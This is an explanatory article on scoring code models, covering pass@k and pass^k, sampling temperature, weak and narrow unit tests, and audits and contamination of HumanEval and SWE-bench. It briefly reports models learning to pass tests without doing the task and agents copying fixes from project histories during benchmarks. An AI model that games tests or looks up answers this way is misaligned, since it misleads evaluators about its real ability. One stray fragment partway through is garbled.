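# Unit tests, similarity scores and developer acceptance: when pass@k can and cannot be used to evaluate code models

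## What is being measured when a code model is scored?

A code model is a language model that writes program text. A developer may describe a task in a sentence and get back a whole function, or start typing and press a key to keep the grey text suggested after the cursor. Both ways of working are common. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, puts the average share of code that comes entirely from AI agents (systems that carry out a programming task over many steps) at about 47%. Developers wrote about 38% with some AI assistance and about 27% by hand. These are self-reports, and the averages add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from bands such as 21–40%.

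A code model can be scored by running its code against tests, by comparing its code with what a human wrote, or by counting how often developers accept its suggestions. These methods measure different things and can rank the same models differently.

### Generation, completion and the size of the gap

Code generation means writing a program or function from a description of what it should do. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. In one of the easiest, the model receives the header `def incr_list(l: list):` and a docstring (a note inside the function explaining its purpose) that asks for the list with every element increased by 1. A correct answer is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.

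Code completion means predicting the code a developer will want at the cursor, given the code around it. If the developer of `incr_list` has typed `return [i +` and paused, the model has to supply `1 for i in l]`. Everyday code often has no docstring, so the model has to infer the developer's intention from the surrounding code.

The amount of that surrounding code the model is given varies. *Green AI* (2026), a study of the resources needed to run code completion, separates left-to-right completion, where the model has only the code before the gap, from fill-in-the-middle, where it also has the code after. Fill-in-the-middle is closer to how developers work in an editor, since they mostly change existing files. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they cannot use what comes after the gap. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and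 colleagues (2022) got around this by cutting training documents into three pieces at random and moving the middle piece to the end, so that the model has both sides before it writes the middle.

The gap itself can be almost any size:

- **The rest of a line, or a single call to a library function.** Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CARET*, describe this as the most frequent kind of request in completion that draws on a whole project. An editor can make one at every pause in typing.
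- **A block of several lines, or an arbitrary stretch of code.** Bavarian and colleagues tested their models on 1,033 single-line gaps, 5,815 multi-line gaps and 1,640 gaps at random positions, all of them cut from the solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems.
- **A whole function body.** With a docstring above it, this is the same task as code generation, and the two terms meet here.
- **An edit somewhere else.** A developer who renames a parameter from `fish` to `food` will want the same change further down the file, and perhaps in another file that calls the function.

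Edits differ from the other gaps because their location isn't marked in advance. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) defines a task in which the model has to predict both where the next change goes and what it is. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, now handles completions and edits with one model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) divides the work by distance from the cursor: a completion strictly continues the text at the cursor, a "next edit" rewrites code between two lines above it and five below, and a long-distance edit falls anywhere outside that range. Completion still accounts for more than 70% of the occasions when Copilot could make a suggestion.

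Repository-level completion is completion, of any length, that depends on code in other files of the same project. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the developer's line contained `get_by_id(order1.id)` and the model most often predicted `get_by_id(1)`. The prediction is valid Python, but it is wrong because of what the rest of the program contains.

### Three ways to keep score

Offline evaluation scores a model on a stored dataset, without live users. Typically, a researcher removes a piece of finished code and asks the model to replace it. Online evaluation scores a model by what developers do with its suggestions while they work. Tests and comparisons with human code are normally used in offline evaluation, while acceptance is measured in online evaluation.

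Scoring code by running it requires unit tests. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the result. For `incr_list`, it might pass in `[1, 2, 3]` and check that `[2, 3, 4]` comes back. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The tests are meant to establish functional correctness, which is whether the code does what it is supposed to do. The usual score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions passes all the tests of a problem, averaged over problems. To compute it, someone has to write the tests and get the program to run. If the model is filling a gap in the middle of a large project, the relevant part of that project has to run too. The code also has to run on a sealed-off machine, because nobody can be sure in advance what generated code will do.

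Similarity scores require much less than unit tests because they compare the generated code with a reference solution, the human-written code that a dataset treats as the right answer, without running anything. Exact match checks whether the two are identical, edit similarity counts the characters someone would have to change, and BLEU counts shared runs of words. References for completion tasks take almost no work to create, because anyone can delete a line from a file on a public code-hosting site and use that line as the reference. Wang and colleagues use three test sets, with 2,124, 1,600 and 687 tasks, that all supply a human reference for each gap, and their main score is exact match.

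Counting acceptances requires a product and people who use it. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers using JetBrains' editors accept a suggestion by pressing the tab key, and can dismiss it with the escape key or keep typing. To compare two models fairly, a company runs an A/B experiment, a live trial that randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the product. A university group with a new model and no users cannot run such a trial. Copilot's trials mostly last a week or more, and their results also depend on parts of the product other than the model. When the Copilot team kept the model fixed and only stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, dismissals per user fell by 22.40%.

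The Copilot team uses all three measures. It runs unit tests on completions cut from HumanEval, checks edits against suggestions that people have labelled good, acceptable or bad, and then gives users the candidates that pass.

### From matching text to running programs

BLEU, an early score for code models, was introduced in 2002 for machine translation. It measures how many short runs of words, usually up to four in length, a translation shares with a human one. Fried (2024), in *Evaluation*, a lecture for a university course on code generation, recalls that before 2020 most of the code being evaluated was short and researchers scored it with BLEU or exact match. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, surveyed the datasets that paired natural language with code and found that most provided no way to check whether a program was correct, which left earlier researchers little choice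 but to measure textual similarity.

Kulal and colleagues built a dataset that included tests. They collected 18,356 C++ programs that had solved problems on the competition site Codeforces, and paid 59 crowdworkers to describe each line in pseudocode, plain language that follows the steps of a program. The system had to turn the pseudocode back into a program that compiled and passed both the tests it could see and a hidden set. Exact match would have been a poor measure because it rejects correct code that differs from the reference. If `b` is a true-or-false variable, for example, `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` do the same thing, but exact match accepts only the one in the reference. Whole programs can also differ and still be correct, and the dataset has roughly 27 different accepted programs for each problem.

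Running the programs also showed how rarely a whole program was right, which scoring line by line would have missed. Kulal and colleagues put each predicted line into the human-written program and ran the tests, and 84–87% of the lines passed. Yet on unseen problems, the system's first choice was right in every line for only 18.2% of programs, because a few small errors are enough to make a fifteen-line program fail.

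Chen and colleagues later credited this work with the pass@k measure, though Kulal and colleagues called theirs "success rate at B" and defined it slightly differently. B is the maximum number of attempts, and in each one the system may compile a program and run it on the visible tests. It must then submit a single program, which is also run on the hidden tests.

A year later, *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere et al., 2020) did the same for translation between C++, Java and Python, where earlier work had relied mainly on BLEU. Its test set had 852 functions that existed in parallel in the three languages, and a translation counted as correct if it returned the same output as the reference for every test input. From C++ to Java, 60.9% of the translations were correct but only 3.1% were identical to the reference, so exact match would have rejected nearly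 all of the correct translations.

Their case against BLEU is less clear-cut. They report that it correlates poorly with correct behaviour, but in their own results both scores rank the six language pairs in exactly the same order. Java to C++ is highest (BLEU 97.0, 80.9% correct) and Python to Java is lowest (BLEU 64.6, 24.7% correct). BLEU does get the size of the differences badly wrong. Six averages from one model are weak evidence of whether BLEU can identify individual correct programs or rank competing models.

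Chen and colleagues then proposed that code generation from docstrings should be evaluated the same way, and released HumanEval. They wrote the problems by hand because their model, Codex, had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to published problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems in one attempt each. By late 2025, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), scores had passed 95%.

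One of their two main arguments for running tests is that many different programs do the same thing, and a comparison with a single reference cannot account for them all. Fried illustrates this with the list-incrementing problem from HumanEval, where `[i - 1 for i in l]` is wrong although it differs from the reference by only one character, while a loop that builds the new list element by element is correct but looks nothing like the reference.

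This seems to me-free

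## How is pass@k computed, and what does it need?

A language model usually writes a different program each time it attempts the same task. In ten attempts at `incr_list`, for example, it may write three functions that pass every test and seven that don't. Pass@k uses these counts to estimate the probability that at least one of k attempts will pass every test.

Suppose a model has written n programs for a problem, and c of them pass all the tests. Pick k of the n at random, without picking any program twice. The number of possible picks is C(n, k), read as "n choose k". A pick contains no working program only when all k come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) picks like that. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of picking nothing but failures, so for one problem

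pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. If there are fewer than k failures, every pick includes a working program and the problem scores 1. Chen and colleagues, who introduced this formula along with HumanEval, generated 200 programs per problem and used values of k up to 100.

Of the ten attempts at `incr_list`, three work, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of programs that work. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs from the ten and 21 ways to pick five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

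### A shortcut that scores too low

Putting an estimated success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, instead of counting, underestimates pass@k on average when k is greater than 1. For example, if each attempt works with probability 0.3, then five attempts all fail with probability 0.7⁵, so pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. That would be correct if 0.3 were the model's true success rate, but it is an estimate from ten programs. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the score less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

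A smaller example shows the exact bias. A model that succeeds half the time has a true pass@2 of 0.75. If it generates two programs, both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one works half the time, and both work a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in those three cases, which average 0.625 when weighted by how often they occur. The counting formula gives 0, 1 and 1, and their weighted average is the true value of 0.75.

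The counting formula is right on average for any n of at least k. Any k of the n independent programs are k independent attempts, so the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction in the formula is the share of groups of k in which every program fails, so its average is also (1 − p)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut gives too low a score even when n is more than five times k. The gap narrows as n grows, so a laboratory that uses the shortcut can appear to have a better model by generating more programs.

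Another option is to generate exactly k programs and count the problem as solved if any of them works. Chen and colleagues describe this as the earlier practice. It is unbiased but noisy, because each problem can score only 0 or 1. For a problem with a true success rate of 0.3, the standard deviation of the pass@5 estimate is 0.37 with 5 programs and about 0.04 with 200. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that model rankings become unstable as k approaches n. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) gives two to four times k as a reasonable minimum for the number of programs.

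More programs per problem cannot make up for having few problems, though. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. With M problems and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + v/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the success rate between problems and v is the average variance of a single attempt. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. Suppose success rates average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.3 between problems. On 164 problems, the size of HumanEval, one attempt each gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points and ten attempts each give 2.5. No number of attempts gets it below 2.3, if the aim is to know how the model would do on other problems of the same kind.

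Many published scores come from a single attempt per problem. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such scores vary on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from GitHub projects, where unit tests check each fix. They ran three models in two agent programs, at two temperature settings, ten times each. Within each set-up, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A claimed improvement of two or three points from one run could easily be luck.

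### Equal pass@1, unequal pass@5

Two models with the same pass@1 can behave very differently. On a benchmark with two problems and ten attempts at each, model A might always solve one problem and never solve the other, while model B solves each problem in five of its ten attempts.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | all five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (10 of 10, 0 of 10) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B (5 of 10, 5 of 10) | 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

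More attempts do nothing for model A. Model B almost always finds a solution within five, but almost never succeeds five times running.

The ranking of real models can also change with k, though on a smaller scale. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues trained one model in two ways, rewarding it either only for passing all the tests or for the share of tests passed. The all-tests version scored slightly lower at pass@1 (40.6% against 40.9%) but higher at pass@16 (57.6% against 55.6%). Because of such reversals, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at several values of k, from 1 to 256.

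The last column of the table is a measure of its own, called pass^k. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, where a customer gets one conversation and the agent needs to handle it properly every time. The counting is the same as before, except that all k programs must now come from the c successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

DeepSWE-preview, one of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can be wider outside programming. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% every time. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and completed 47.53%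 of the tasks every time.

These scores can't be calculated from pass@1 alone. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, so the probability that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. That calculation works for a single task with a fixed success rate, but it can be far off for a benchmark average. Devstral-2, another model in the SWE-bench study, had a pass@1 of 63.5%. If it had a 63.5% chance of solving every task, its pass@5 would be 99.4% and its pass^5 would be 10.3%. The measured values were 76.2% and 49.1%, because the model solves some tasks nearly always and others nearly never, much like model A.

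When k is large enough, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts counts almost as much as one it always solves, so pass@k measures reliability poorly. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a chosen probability, such as 50% or 90%. I think this is easier to interpret than pass@256, although estimating it also takes many attempts per problem.

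### Who picks the working program?

When k is above 1, pass@k gives credit if any of the k samples is a working program, but somebody still has to find that program. Chen and colleagues describe the score as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples.

The 2021 Codex results show how much the score depends on having tests to choose between samples. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each. When the researchers generated 100 samples per problem and chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), it solved 44.5%. When they instead ran the tests and chose a sample that passed, it solved 77.5%. A developer without tests would have got a result of something like 44.5%.

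A few visible tests can find a correct sample almost as often as an oracle, which always picks a correct sample if there is one. APPS is a set of competition-style problems whose statements include three examples of input and correct output. On the introductory problems, 4.1% of Codex's samples were correct. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 samples per problem and kept those that got the three examples right. A sample picked from these was correct 22.8% of the time. An oracle would have succeeded on 25.0% of the problems, the share for which at least one of the 1,000 samples was correct.

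Selection has improved since then, including for larger tasks:

- *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) made eight attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task. A single attempt solved 67.0%. Language models that reviewed and compared the eight, without access to the hidden tests, brought this to 76.4%, and a perfect choice would have reached 79.0%.
- *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) had eight candidate fixes for each of the same 500 tasks. The best single run solved 343. Choosing each fix by the tests its own run had written solved 346, which is hardly better, but running each fix against tests from the other runs solved 376. A perfect choice would have solved 408.

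That second result makes sense to me, because an agent that has misunderstood an issue will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding, and its fix will pass them.

A higher pass@k does not help a user who has no good way to choose among the generated programs. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), choosing perfectly among 8 programs solved 81.1% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and choosing perfectly among 64 solved 86.3%. Choosing at random solved 66.2% in both cases.

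### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often. Chen and colleagues found that a model with 679 million parameters did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. For Codex-S they used 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. Their explanation was that higher temperatures produce more varied programs, and a problem counts as solved under pass@k if at least one of them works.

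That explanation is incomplete because, for any single problem, the best temperature is the same for every k (Jeong 2026, *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*). If attempts are independent, all use the same temperature, and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This rises with p, so the temperature that gives the highest p also gives the highest pass@k. The best temperature for a benchmark can change with k only because problems differ. At k = 1, a loss on an easy problem lowers the score as much as an equal gain on a hard one raises it. At k = 100, the model will solve the easy problem anyway, so the score depends on the hard ones.

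Jeong's example has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. At temperature t, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.60 − 0.30t on an easy problem and 0.25 + 0.15t on a hard one. The best temperature is 0 for k = 1, about 0.32 for k = 3, 0.54 for k = 5 and 0.67 for k = 10. With other numbers, the best temperature falls as k rises, so the usual increase is not a mathematical law. *Devstral* (2025), a report on a coding model, reports a pass@1 of around 43% at all four temperatures tested, and the lower temperatures tended to do better with several attempts.

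The best temperature differs between problems. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically generated 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures, for four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning questions. The best mix of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature for each k. So for a fair comparison, it is usually enough to tune one temperature per model and per k, on problems outside the test set, and to report it.

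Rounding and the way servers batch requests can change a model's output even at temperature 0, which some evaluators use to make results repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues still saw scores vary between runs at temperature 0, and DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of tasks at that setting, compared with 31.4% at temperature 1.

### Which k to report

Autocomplete usually shows one suggestion, so pass@1 is the relevant score. If an editor showed three, pass@3 would be an upper limit on its usefulness, reached only if the developer read all three and recognised the one that works.

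A larger k makes sense when a program can check the candidates. For someone who has trustworthy tests and can run 50 candidates, pass@50 is the figure to use, with the temperature tuned for k = 50. Without those tests, the success rate of the candidate the selection method picks is a better measure.

For an agent, the right metric is normally also pass@1, averaged over several runs. A run can take many steps and cost real money, and a developer who hands over a task wants it done. Each run counts as one attempt, even if the agent sees tests fail and repairs its code five times within it. pass^k is also useful when people will rely on the agent for the same kind of task every day.

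Pass@k's counting formula doesn't apply when a model is given the result of each failed attempt before making the next. The attempts aren't interchangeable, since the third depends on what went wrong in the second, so they need a different score. *Seq@K* (2026) evaluates models in this setting.

### Tests are not attempts

In the formula, n is the number of complete programs, not the number of tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, a different paper from the 2025 one) shows what happens when someone confuses the two. One agent submits a program that passes 4 of 10 tests, and another submits a program that passes 2 of 5. Putting these test counts into the formula gives pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.000. But each agent made one attempt and failed, so c is 0 and n is 1, which is too few to estimate pass@5.

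The formula goes wrong because tests of one program aren't independent attempts at the problem. One correct program is enough to solve the problem, but a program must pass every test to be correct. Jiang and colleagues say that current benchmarks make this mistake, but they examine only their own implementation, run on synthetic results, so it is hard to know how common the mistake is. Their corrected score, called reliability@k, is ordinary pass@k with n counted correctly, so despite its name it still requires only one success in k.

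Reporting the average share of tests passed is legitimate if it is clearly labelled, but it gives a much higher score than requiring every test to pass. In a small trial by the same researchers, an agent attempted five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its fixes passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it solved only one task. One failed fix passed all 644 tests of behaviour that already worked but neither of the two tests for the bug.

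### Five conditions

Pass@k makes sense only if all of the following hold.

1. **Someone has stated what the code should do.** Anthropic's guide suggests that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a solution passes, and that the task description should make clear everything the tests check. This goes wrong surprisingly often. *Seq@K* had to exclude 15 of its 100 programming tasks because the tests called a function that the prompt never named. A strong model that fails a task 100 times out of 100 has most often met a broken task.

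2. **The program runs once the model's output is in place.** HumanEval functions run on their own, but code from a larger project needs the rest of that project around it. The program should also behave the same way each time: when Chen and colleagues built training problems from real projects, they checked the problems repeatedly and threw out those whose results changed between runs. Completion datasets often fall at this hurdle or the one before.

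3. **Any valid solution can pass the tests, and a wrong one can't.** Tests shouldn't depend on a variable name or file path that the task leaves open. The opposite fault, tests too weak to catch wrong code, inflates the score.

4. **There is a safe place to run the code.** Chen and colleagues ran Codex's programs in gVisor, software that puts a barrier between a program and the machine it runs on, and used firewall rules to block almost all network connections.

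5. **The attempts are independent.** Each one must start from the same clean state. Li, Ko and colleagues reset the database before every attempt, because a record left behind by one attempt could help or hinder the next. Subtler links matter too. If all the attempts in a batch share some hidden condition, such as a slow server that makes correct programs time out, they tend to succeed or fail together. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that this pushes pass^k above the value that independent attempts with the same average success rate would give. It pushes pass@k below it, for the same reason that model A gains nothing from a second try.

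## When tests exist, what can a passing score hide?

Pass@k is too high when weak tests let wrong code through, and too low when narrow tests fail right code.

### Two mistakes, in code

Problem 58 in HumanEval asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a wrong answer from ChatGPT that passed the original tests. In condensed form, the mistake looks like this:

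```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The variable `shared` already holds the right answer, but the last line turns the sorted list back into a set, which has no guaranteed order. Small sets of numbers often come out sorted by chance, as in one of the original tests, where the function correctly returns `[2, 3]` for `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`. But if both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, standard Python returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

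The opposite mistake occurs in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 GitHub issues. One issue asks that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, take account of type hints, the notes in which a programmer declares that a value is, say, a string. The developer who fixed it put part of the work into a new function, and the tests start by importing that function by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
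```

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A model that does the same work in a function called `read_hint` fails before any checks run. In another example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the task describes one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fix the described bug and fail on the other two. OpenAI calls such tests "wide", but like narrow tests, they fail a correct solution to the stated task.

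The two errors may not cancel out, because they can affect different models. Weak tests raise the score of a model that forgets edge cases, while narrow tests lower the score of one that organises its code differently from the original developer.

### Coverage and planted faults

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Low coverage is a clear warning, since tests can't catch a fault in a line they never reach. High coverage is much less informative. HumanEval's tests run the line with the mistake in the faulty `common`, along with every other line, but still miss it. A test that called the function and ignored the result would also reach 100%. Branch coverage is stricter, since it measures whether the tests have taken both ways through each `if`, but it has the same limitation.

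Mutation testing measures how many planted faults a test suite catches. It runs the tests on many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`. The score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Suppose the correct `common` ends with `return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))`, and one mutant has `list` in place of `sorted`. This mutant still passes the test with `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, although coverage is complete. Its survival shows that a test is missing, and adding the `[6, 8, 1]` case catches it.

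Some mutants can't be caught because they behave the same as the original, as when `x * 2` becomes `x + x`. Someone has to separate these from the mutants that survive because the tests are weak. The planted faults may also differ greatly from the mistakes that models make.

### HumanEval+

Liu and colleagues applied these ideas to HumanEval in 2023. ChatGPT supplied about 30 inputs per problem, and a program then altered them, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The expected output for each new input came from the reference solution. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per problem. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 9.6 in the original HumanEval, while Chen and colleagues gave 7.7.

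GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%, and almost all of the 26 models scored lower. Liu and colleagues also report that the new tests changed the ranking, but their evidence for this is less convincing. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, went from a tie with ChatGPT to a lead of 64.6% to 63.4%, a difference of two problems. When the researchers sampled many programs per problem instead of taking each model's single most likely one, ChatGPT stayed ahead, 62.5% to 54.5%.

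They then asked how few of the new tests would do the same job. They kept the original tests and added only enough to match the full suite on one criterion at a time:

| Tests used | Tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to match the full suite's branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
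| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

A small suite chosen to match the full suite's coverage lowered GPT-4's score by only 2.4 points, compared with 12.2 for the full suite. Choosing tests by the mutants they caught worked better, though not for every model. StarCoder scored 32.9% with either small suite and 29.3% with the full one. The most useful tests were those that had caught real mistakes by other models.

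This method relies on correct reference solutions, but 18 of HumanEval's 164 were faulty, ten of them because of wrong logic. For instance, a function for checking dates rejected 31 December because it lacked the brackets needed to make Python evaluate `or` before `and`. The original tests had missed this error. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

### Tests borrowed from real projects

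SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request in which a developer submitted the original fix. The developer wrote those tests to check that fix, not every fix someone might propose. OpenAI tried to address this in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Many weak tests remained, and SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of each project's tests on fixes from three tools. Of the fixes that had passed the benchmark, 7.8% failed, which lowered the tools' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

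*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new tests. The model first wrote tests for the code around each fix, then created wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and finally wrote tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing fixes from the 30 leading agents, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

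One task, from the web framework Django, requires code that hands a database password to another program. The code must first convert the password to a string, which the reference solution does with `str(passwd)`. The original test uses only the password `'secret'`, which is already a string, so 25 fixes that leave out the conversion passed.

Increasing coverage again had little effect on scores. The first batch of new tests lowered scores by 10.34 points on average. Filling gaps in coverage increased the average drop to 11.30 points, and adding the tests built from wrong fixes increased it to 14.56.

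The one-in-five figure depends on the new tests being fair. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that their tests for 53 were too narrow because the tests copied details of the reference fix. They corrected those tests and kept the tasks. Without the 53 tasks, the stronger tests reject 1,683 fixes, about 15%, and the average loss is 11.22 points. Even this lower rate is about twice what running the existing tests had revealed. Weak tests also cause problems in training, because a model optimised against tests can learn to pass them without doing the task.

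OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, mostly found the opposite fault, tests that can reject correct code. It covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They judged 59.4% of the tasks faulty: 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% tested behaviour that the task description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

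Those percentages apply to hard tasks, where faulty ones are expected to be more common. But if the engineers were right, 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82, are faulty, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The research group Epoch AI had estimated the share at 5% to 10%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved. If 82 tasks are faulty, further gains would be weak evidence of greater skill.

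Some evidence suggests that narrow tests lower models' scores less than this implies. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) includes a small check in which project maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 issues. They found a valid fix for only one of those issues. A test can reject some correct solutions even when most of the code that fails it is wrong.

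OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from another group, but it withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark in July 2026. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Most had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. For 4.1% of the public tasks in the first review and 9.4% in the second, the most common complaint was weak tests.

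Weak tests are probably more common than that. When Yu and colleagues tried their method on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.46 points. A missing test is harder for a reviewer to notice than a test that demands an unexplained function name. Constructing wrong fixes and checking whether they pass exposes such gaps.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for the individual tasks, so other researchers can't recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard score come with an audit trail that includes what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, what was done about leaked answers, and a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks.

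### When the model has seen the answer

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although no model could score much above 70% if all the benchmark's broken tasks were impossible. Weak tests and good guesses may explain part of the excess over 70%, but a model can also pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer.

Contamination means that a model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or solutions, which is hard to avoid when the data and the benchmark both come from public projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified over as many as 15 turns, and all three could reproduce reference fixes or exact details for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recalled a change to Django's rules for usernames. Such probing proves that leaks exist but doesn't measure how many points they add to a model's score.

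A clearer sign is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. Knowing the original fix is especially useful when the tests are narrow, because the model can copy the fix's arbitrary choices.

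Writing problems by hand, as Chen and colleagues did for HumanEval, protects a benchmark only until people post the solutions online. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found a performance gap of 32–62.5% between the problems most and least similar to training data in HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Some of that gap may instead be due to difficulty, because problems that resemble a lot of public code may also be easier.

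Agents can also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories. According to Hyrax (2026), an industry blog, researchers at the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. When they sealed off the history and restricted internet access, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop is large, but it would have been much larger if the model had needed every fix it retrieved, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking.

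Private code solves part of the problem. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses codebases licensed from companies, with tasks whose solutions aren't on the public internet. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so if success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks, the standard error is at least 9 percentage points no matter how many times each model attempts them. Outsiders also can't inspect private tests for the faults that public audits keep finding.

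### When every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the maximum, that their scores no longer show which is better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used language model benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation.

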